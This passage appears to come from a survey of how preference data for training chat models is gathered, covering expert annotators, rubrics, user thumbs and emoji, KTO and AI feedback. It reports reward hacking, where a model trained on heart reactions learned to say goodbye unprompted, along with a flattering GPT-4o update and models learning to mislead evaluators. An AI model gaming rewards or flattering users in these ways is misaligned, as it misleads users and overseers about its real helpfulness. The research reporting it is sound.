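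These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The programming result was already weak evidence about annotators, since a model that learns to pass only simple tests has done what it was rewarded for.

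The evaluators' error rates were already high before RLHF, and those earlier rates should not depend on the bugs. People misjudged more than 40% of the answers to questions, where guessing would give 50%. They did not have time to read the whole passage, which would take about a quarter of an hour at normal speed. The programming students had ten minutes and could run the code, but they were still wrong 31% of the time. Relevant training evidently does not guarantee that someone will find an error in the time allowed. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more expert evaluators would have done better.

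### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how two groups of people responded to planted errors. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answer 40 general questions in 12 ways each. Some versions contained minor errors, such as invented names and wrong numbers, and others contained major ones, such as false claims and bad advice. One answer about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji also varied the answers' length and quality of English.

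A group of 377 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons between these answers. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, made 200. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
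| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the longer correct answers 66 points above equally long answers with major errors, which corresponds to a 59% win rate if a tie counts as half a win. Among the graduates, the gap was 270 points, or an 83% win rate. The crowdworkers also rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The graduates did not, but a single wrong name or number hardly affected their ratings, and they rated long answers with several minor errors about as highly as short correct ones.

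When asked separately about accuracy, the crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct answers (955 versus 963).

The graduates were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and Wu and Aji had deliberately left out questions that needed special expertise. Doubting Floga, for example, takes no specialist training. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison and may just have read more carefully. If so, a developer could get much of the same improvement by paying ordinary annotators to take their time. The graduates' ratings are also imprecise, because Wu and Aji spread only 200 comparisons over 12 versions.

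### Two crowdworkers and two experts

Ordinary preference data has no planted errors, and often no known right answer. Researchers can still give the same comparison to specialists and non-specialists and see how often they choose differently. Miranda and colleagues did this in 2024 for MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models with this data, the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, and there were 227 annotators in total.

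*Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) reanalysed these judgements and found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. This is not directly comparable with the 73% agreement among general annotators in other projects, because the experts could also declare a tie. If one expert preferred a response and the other saw no difference, that counted as a disagreement.

When two experts disagree, there is no majority to compare with the crowd's, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different answers in 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners in 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one side declared a tie. If the split judgements are included, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling them.

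The 9.2% may not all be the effect of expertise, because two pairs of experts would sometimes contradict each other too. MultiPref has only one pair of experts per comparison, so that rate can't be measured from its data, but a rough calculation gives an idea of it. Suppose one of the three possible answers is right, and every annotator, expert or not, picks it two times in three and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Any two annotators then disagree half the time, as the experts did. When two pairs of such annotators are each unanimous, the pairs give different answers in about 20% of cases. They name opposite winners in roughly 7% to 10%, depending on how often a tie is the right answer.

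Jha's figures are close to these, so most of the reversals could be ordinary disagreement. The calculation probably overstates the role of chance, though, because real comparisons vary in difficulty and annotators are less likely to contradict each other by accident on the easy ones.

Jha's second dataset also suggests that expertise is not the main cause. For MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same responses. Both groups were well qualified, but they chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 cases where each group was unanimous. Still, the crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref do not seem interchangeable, because three language models that Jha used as judges all agreed somewhat more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

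### Why a reward model may suffer more than a leaderboard

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models separately by the experts' and the crowdworkers' judgements, and the two rankings were identical. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, so disagreements in its favour and against it largely cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

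The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one of the six models would move was 28%. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, it would be 86%, and with twenty, a change would be almost certain. Public leaderboards often list many more models than that.

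A reward model learns from individual comparisons, not from their average. If all six models made subtle factual errors equally often, and experts noticed them but crowdworkers didn't, both groups would still rank the models the same way, because the missed errors would help each model about as often as they hurt it. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices would learn nothing about these errors, while one trained on the experts' choices would learn to penalise them.

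Jha conjectured the harm to reward models but did not test it. One reason to doubt it is that random mistakes largely cancel out in training too, as Nie and colleagues' experiment with single judgements suggested. The value of specialist labels therefore depends on whether they differ from crowdworkers' labels at random or mostly on a particular kind of response, such as one with a hidden error. A mistake that most non-specialists share can make a worse response score higher than a better one, whereas random disagreement only narrows the gap between their scores.

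A direct test would train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers', then try both on responses with known errors. *ResponseRank* comes close, since it trained reward models on MultiPref. But it used one randomly chosen judgement out of the four for each comparison and tested the models against the majority of all four, so its results can't separate the effects of the two groups' labels.

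### When qualified people want different things

Specialists sometimes disagree even when none of them has made an error. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, hired 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering, accepting only those who got every question right in a qualifying test. Three of these experts rated each of 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in a pair solved the same problem but differed in number of comments, division into functions, efficiency or readability.

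The experts used a scale from 0, a strong preference for the first program, to 5, a strong preference for the second. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for numbers chosen at random from 0 to 5. The gap was widest for comments, at 1.93, so the experts agreed on that question about as often as chance would predict. For one pair of programs that generate Fibonacci numbers, one expert gave the heavily commented version the strongest possible preference, while the other two preferred the version with fewer comments.

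The average gap was 1.67 even on efficiency, which has a mathematical definition. One program may be faster on typical inputs and the other in the worst case, and the problem description did not always specify which mattered.

None of this makes the experts unreliable. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said that such choices depend on company and project requirements, which the annotators did not have. Instructions can settle a question of this kind, but hiring more qualified people won't. For the code in HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required software engineering experience but still gave annotators instructions on comments and style.

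### From choosing to writing rubrics

Developers increasingly ask specialists to list what a good response must contain, rather than to choose between two responses. The list is called a rubric, and someone scores each criterion separately. For the leaking tap, a plumber might give two points for telling the user to shut off the water first and two for identifying a worn washer as the likely cause, and take away three for recommending a part that doesn't fit. The total can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, without a reward model trained on comparisons.

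Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do such work for *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. According to Dzieza, AI companies had begun to worry that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement this way, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work in their fields.

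In this work, one person writes a request, an ideal response and a rubric, which can take hours, and another reviews them. Others use rubrics to grade a chatbot's responses. Sometimes the customer wants only requests that current models fail. This makes sense for training, because a model can't learn from a rubric if all its responses get full marks.

Writing a rubric also makes better use of a specialist's time than comparing two responses, because the rubric can be used to score every future response to the same request. Another model usually does the scoring. A reader can also see from a rubric why a response scored badly, which isn't clear from a bare preference.

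In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. They also describe weaknesses educational researchers have found in rubrics. An overall impression of an essay can influence the marks for individual criteria, and a rubric's author may not anticipate something an experienced reader would notice. Qualities such as persuasiveness are hard to list in advance.

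Paying a specialist does not guarantee specialist work either. Companies that sell this data forbid workers to use AI, but Dzieza describes a retail expert who broke this rule after her time allowance for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to make her requests too hard for them.

### Lawyers try both methods

Rubrics and comparisons are hard to evaluate against each other because each is a way of deciding which response is better. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by producing legal documents of deliberately different quality and testing which method ranked them in the intended order.

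They started with 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Sixteen concerned business transactions and 14 litigation. One task was to revise a clause in a client's favour, and another was to answer the arguments in an opponent's brief. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other legal experts had reviewed it. The rubrics awarded points for substance, structure and style and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

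Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the responses. The researchers instructed it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad sample. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had reviewed several ways of varying the quality and judged that this one produced differences like those in junior lawyers' work.

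The 51 annotators were practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one response at each of the three levels. The attorney either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
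| Individual judgements favouring the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers calculated it for each task after combining all the attorneys' judgements. With three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 means the combined judgements gave exactly the intended order for most tasks. Individual comparisons were much less reliable, at 66.9%, where chance would give 50%. Each task had about 51 comparisons, and combining them removed many of the individual errors.

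The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria rarely distinguished between the levels. When Yang and colleagues checked the criteria one at a time, responses from different levels received the same number of points in about three quarters of cases. Ignoring the deductions made little difference.

The comparisons may have benefited from differences in response length, which have little to do with legal judgement. The better responses tended to be longer, and an attorney who spends less than two minutes on two legal documents may be influenced by length. The researchers regenerated some of the lower-quality responses to reverse which response in each pair was longer, and had returning attorneys judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the comparisons' overall figure from 66.9%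 to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%.

That estimate may understate how well the comparisons measured quality. A careful legal analysis often has to be longer because it covers more exceptions, so some of the preference for length may have been a preference for quality. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps an excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it.

The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers created the quality levels by prompting. An instruction to write an excellent document does not guarantee one, and even GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a check, ranked the "excellent" response above the "good" one in only 69 of 100 pairs. Harvey's experts had also written their rubrics for another purpose, so the criteria may have had little to do with the six qualities the researchers varied. A rubric written for those qualities might have done much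 better.

Yang and colleagues did not plant legal errors in the documents either. The attorneys had to recognise deeper and more precise writing, which is a different skill from noticing that a confident paragraph misstates the law. The researchers also did not train models on the two kinds of judgement, so it is still unknown whether comparisons or rubrics would do more to stop a chat model from learning to make convincing mistakes.

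## The case for learning from users' thumbs and reactions

Software engineers disagreed about which of two programs was better partly because nobody had told them what the project needed. The person who asked for the program would usually know. Someone who asks about a leaking tap can also follow the advice and see whether the tap still drips, while an annotator, even one who is a plumber, can only judge whether the advice looks right.

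Supporters of learning from users start from this difference. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) object that RLHF treats paid annotators as stand-ins for users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and users may have other goals and values. On this view, developers aim to be useful to the people who use the model, so the model should learn from them directly. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) add that people now ask about so many subjects that annotators will be unfamiliar with some of them, and call users the best experts on responses to their own prompts. The claim about users' expertise is less convincing when people ask because they do not know the answer.

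Users also far outnumber annotators, and they give feedback for free. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in a public collection of chats. They found that, for datasets of equal size, those drawn from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. Because users react to the model they are currently using, a developer also gets on-policy data without booking weekly batches from a vendor.

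### What the buttons collect

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected feedback from users in May 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a comment box with checkboxes based on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Users who asked for a new response could say whether it was better than the first, worse, or the same. The paper also reports that OpenAI used responses that users had flagged as untrue, together with extra labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

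Cooper and Zafiroglu criticize these buttons. After surveying 526 ChatGPT users, they concluded that the interface encourages quick, individual remarks about performance and gives users no way to discuss the model's purpose with each other or with the company. Developers can learn from clicks which responses users liked, but users have no say in how developers use that information.

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can react to a response by holding a finger on it and choosing an emoji. Products can also record what people do, such as copying a response or asking the same question again. In a sample of 400,000 conversation turns, *UXBench* (2026) found that explicit feedback was far rarer than such actions. But the actions are harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may have no reason to copy the text,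 and that some kinds of response attract more reactions than others. *UXBench* therefore studied the turns around explicit dislikes and wrote rules for spotting similar cases, such as a follow-up sent too soon for the user to have read the response.

A thumbs click also changes what the company may do with the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb under a response from Claude, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may train models on it. Under Anthropic's 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the company normally keeps chats for 30 days if the user has declined to let it train on them, so one click can extend storage for that user from 30 days to as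 long as five years.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* contains a similar rule. If people who have opted out of training click a thumb, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A separate version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, written for business customers, says the company will not train on their chats by default, except when they give feedback. The owner of a team account can switch the feedback buttons off. Even a one-bit rating therefore gives the company the right to use all the surrounding text, which a reward model needs to learn what the user was reacting to.

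### Training a classifier on single responses

The simplest way to use clicks without pairs is to train a classifier, a model that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up. If the classifier gives a thumbs-up the probability p, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the user clicked thumbs up} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if the user clicked thumbs down} \end{cases}$$

When p, the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for a thumbs-up and 1.61 for a thumbs-down. The only change from the Bradley–Terry loss is that p depends on one response's score instead of the difference between two responses' scores. After training, developers can use p as a reward.

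Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses. They took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful responses, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in new pairs than a reward model trained on whole pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. The test shows that training can work without pairs, but the labels still came from people who had seen both responses, so it doesn't show that a user who sees only one response judges it as well.

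In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained its successor on the results in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). About 31% of users gave feedback, but roughly 30% of participants held conversations that were hostile, toxic or meant to trick the bot. To filter out unreliable feedback, the researchers trained a classifier on some of the clicks to predict the others, then removed users whose clicks contradicted its predictions too often.

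A classifier trained on the raw clicks labelled messages as good or bad with 80.7% accuracy, and dropping those users raised this to 82.0%. Training on only a quarter as many labels from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, though the comparison favours them because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. Adding the clicks to the paid labels raised accuracy only slightly, to 89.2%.

Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same clicks to train a small version of the chatbot. Users had rated fewer than one message in twenty. Training the chatbot directly on those messages raised the share of good responses, as scored by the researchers' main reward model, from 83.3% to 85.1%. Training a classifier on the clicks first, then using it to label all the other messages, raised the share to 89.5%.

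### Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation

A better loss function may still make direct training worthwhile. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, which needs only a label for whether each response was desirable. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point.

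The method starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of a response y to a prompt x:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model. At the start r is zero, and it rises as the response becomes more likely. The reference point, $z_0$, is the average of r over the responses the model now produces, so it measures how far the model has moved overall. It is the same distance that the penalty in RLHF uses. The value of a rated response is then

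$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if it was desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it was undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The loss is the average of λ − v, with the λ that belongs to each example. In words, training makes liked responses more probable, and disliked ones less probable, relative to the model's general drift.

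Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, $z_0$ is 2, and a response has an r of 5. Then β(r − $z_0$) is 0.3 and σ(0.3) is 0.57, so the loss is 0.43 after a thumbs-up and 0.57 after a thumbs-down. If training raised r to 10 while $z_0$ stayed at 2, the losses would be 0.31 and 0.69. But if the model raised r crudely, by drifting just as far in general, $z_0$ would rise too and the loss would not improve. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to learn what specifically made the response desirable.

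Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require constant sampling, which is slow. The researchers estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

Two features make the method suitable for learning from clicks. First, the curve is flat at both ends, so an example whose r is already far from $z_0$ hardly affects training. An accidental thumbs down on a response that the model has learned to favour strongly therefore does little damage, though the researchers acknowledge that the model may also fail to learn from correct labels that are hard to learn. Second, the weights can compensate for lopsided data. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, the researchers recommend setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

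In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains directly on pairs. On one model, it did so even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model trained on the remaining data beat a set of reference responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a DPO model trained on all the pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so KTO may be no better than DPO, but it evidently lost little from training on less data.

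None of these tests used thumbs from a chat product. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting up comparisons, labeling every preferred response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. Like Han's test, theirs shows that a training method can work without paired comparisons. Neither test shows whether real clicks are good enough to train on, a question Meta's experiment with its chatbot addressed on a much larger scale.

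### A million conversations and a heart emoji

Han and colleagues first looked for a signal that was plainly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They chose the heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction.

To check the link with satisfaction, they looked at whether new users of Meta AI were still active in their second week. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of returning, after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot that day. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. These differences are modest, since if half of all users return, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. The analysis also can't show that better responses brought people back, because cheerful people may both give more hearts and return more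 often.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a classifier that always predicted no heart would be about 99.9% accurate. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. If none of those 100,000 hearts were duplicates, collecting them would have taken about 100 million ordinary messages. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response and the label.

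Every response without a heart got the label 0, whether the user hated it or liked it without reacting. The classifier therefore learned to predict which responses get hearts, which is not quite the same as which responses people like. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to handle the problem.

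They then tested the classifier on ten earlier versions of the chat model. For each version, they averaged its scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts when real users had tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A developer could therefore estimate whether users would give more or fewer hearts before releasing a model. But ten versions is a small sample, and nobody had trained any of them to score well on this classifier.

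Training then used three rewards, each with its own prompts. The chat model sampled four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The third reward, for hearts, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three models. Each model then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

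| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million responses, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts to the models trained to earn them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1% to 19% for the moderate model and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

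Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. Preference rates calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula give a better idea of the size. If each response had its model's average score, the helpfulness reward model would predict that an annotator prefers the baseline's response to the moderate model's 52% of the time, and to the aggressive model's 56% of the time. By annotators' standards, the moderate model was therefore almost as helpful as the baseline, and the aggressive model was noticeably less helpful.

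Users seem to have been rewarding tone. The optimised models used a more positive tone and more exclamation marks, while the length of their responses barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true responses from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

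Optimising for hearts also led to a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the chat model learned to say goodbye. The aggressively optimised version sometimes did so when the user wasn't leaving, and replied to a series of nonsense messages by repeatedly wishing the user a fantastic day. Both optimised models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The classifier's 0.95 correlation did not reveal this problem beforehand, because the earlier models had not been rewarded for ending conversations early.

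Hearts were chosen because they were linked with people coming back, so a model that cuts conversations short may also defeat the purpose of using them. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. The problem extends beyond hearts. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and Nie and colleagues later decided against training Meta's chat characters directly on predicted thumbs.

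### Reading what users write next

Clicks are scarce, so one option is to look for feedback in the conversation itself. Users who get a bad answer often say so or rephrase the question. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such messages into five categories. They found 101 examples in about a third of the 223 public chat-model conversations they examined.

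| What the user does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | 24 |
| Points out an error and explains it | 18 |
| Points out an error without explaining it | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the model | 9 |

The researchers then used a language model to search a million conversations for feedback, and it found 173,859 examples. The model was not very accurate. In conversations a person had already marked, it found 58 of the 101 real examples and flagged 76 other passages, though the researchers considered many of those debatable.

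Training on about 8,400 responses that had drawn positive feedback improved three small models. A human judge preferred the trained models' responses to the original models' 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the original models had not been trained as chat assistants, so almost any set of decent chat responses might have helped them.

Peng and colleagues built a more careful version. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They had a language model sort messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and told it to choose the neutral middle level when in doubt. To find more positive examples, they counted follow-up questions that built on the response as a sign of engagement. Discarding the neutral messages left 186,000 rated responses.

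Their reward model extends the click classifier to the four remaining levels. It estimates the probabilities that a response belongs above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, then adds 1 to their sum to get the score. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 2.7.

The results support the claim that users notice different things from annotators. On a set of hard test pairs designed to catch reward models that favour length or polish over accuracy, the larger of Peng and colleagues' two models chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. They suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, whereas annotators tend to be impressed by length, as earlier projects found. On RewardBench, the standard test, their model scored only 86.0, compared with 95.1 for the best conventional one.

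Refusals were a problem here too, because users complained when the model rightly declined a request. The researchers found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data, but the corrections made the reward model score refusals too high instead of too low. A smaller model trained without the corrections preferred proper refusals only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them. However, its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer was 97.0%, compared with 72.0% with the corrections.

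Other researchers have had less success. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up messages improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the problem is how researchers measure improvement, usually by asking another language model which response is better.

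To show this, they planted errors in good responses. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a model to improve the response, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A strong model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. Real complaints from public chats also helped, raising the strong model's rate from 70% to 89%, although the automatic check behind those two figures agreed poorly with a human check.

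The researchers selected the cases in which only the response written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a judge model to compare it with the response written without the complaint. With the planted errors and the strong model, the judge preferred the corrected response just 54.6% of the time. With real complaints it did so 34% of the time, and otherwise chose the uncorrected response or called a tie. The complaint contained information that both the model writing the response and the judge had missed. This is good evidence that users supply information a developer can't get from a model, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the complaints to revise individual responses and did not show that training on the complaints produces a better chat model.

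They also found that fewer than half of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. Developers can use such messages to personalise a model, as *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes, but using them to train a model for everyone would teach it one person's tastes.

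Written reactions, like clicks, can only reflect what users know. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. This worked for a while in an online shop, where users could see what they had bought, provided that the software reading their reactions did not mistake polite thanks for approval. An earlier version made this mistake, and three of five models collapsed. In a customer-service test, users could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The software read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which users had thanked the agent.

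### Working out which users pay attention

Another way to get more from users is to show them two responses and ask which is better, as ChatGPT sometimes does. This produces ordinary comparisons, so developers can use the usual training methods. But some people click on either one just to make the question go away. A vendor can catch careless annotators by giving them questions with known answers, but developers can't do this in a chat product because users choose what to ask.

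Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response a share μ of the time, and a user's attentiveness η runs from 0 (clicking at random) to 1 (always judging with care), then

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With μ at 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time, a random clicker 50%, and someone halfway between them 65%. After 50 comparisons, the attentive user will have picked it about 40 times and the random clicker about 25, which is enough for the developer to tell them apart without reading any of the responses.

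Different explanations can fit the same clicks. An attentive user with μ at 0.6 and a careless one with μ at 1 and η at 0.2 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. An algorithm then estimates each user's attentiveness from their clicks and from how attentiveness seems to vary among users. It uses the new estimates to update its estimate of that variation, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

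In their experiments, keeping only feedback from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive improved the trained model in all four settings. Its win rate against the untrained model rose from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users looked alike.

However, Cai and Li simulated their 400 users, each of whom made 50 comparisons. A reward model determined the careful choices and the rest were random, so the simulated users behaved much as the formula assumes. Real people are likely to be attentive to some questions and not to others. They also differ in taste, and someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look like a random clicker. Filtering out such people would remove some of the variety that makes users worth consulting. The developer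 could avoid this by first grouping users who ask similar things and estimating μ for each group, as Cai and Li suggest when one value does not fit everyone.

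## The case for letting models do most of the labelling

Cai and Li's filter for careless users needs experts to judge only a few dozen pairs, and those judgements help a developer interpret thousands of clicks. Supporters of AI feedback similarly argue that people should judge a small, well-chosen share of comparisons and models should judge the rest, because careful human judgement is too expensive to use on every pair.

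In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels later. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while models' labels are the reverse. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, but a labelling model that slightly overrates long responses will do so across a million labels. Human annotators also share such biases, so the case for AI feedback depends on whether a small number of good human labels can limit the models' biases.

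### Six cents or 67 cents

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, so the project did not show how well AI labels would work alone. Google's Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison of AI and human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

One estimate put the cost of a label at $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The first figure used GPT-4's prices at the time, and the second used Google Cloud's rate for human labelling, applied to a Reddit post and two short summaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, asking several people about the same pair and hiring specialists, all of which would raise the human price. It also leaves out the cost of setting up the labelling model.

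The labelling model, from Google's PaLM 2 family, read some instructions and both responses, wrote out its reasoning, and then had to answer "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues recorded the probability of each digit instead of the digit itself. Because models tend to favour a response for its position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the model gave response B, on the leaking tap, a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the label would be 0.7. The reward model's loss is then

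$$\text{loss} = -0.7\log P(B \succ D) - 0.3\log P(D \succ B)$$

If the labelling model gives response B a 70% preference, the reward model's training loss is lowest when it also predicts 70%. Training therefore separates the two responses' scores less when the preference is weak than when it is strong.

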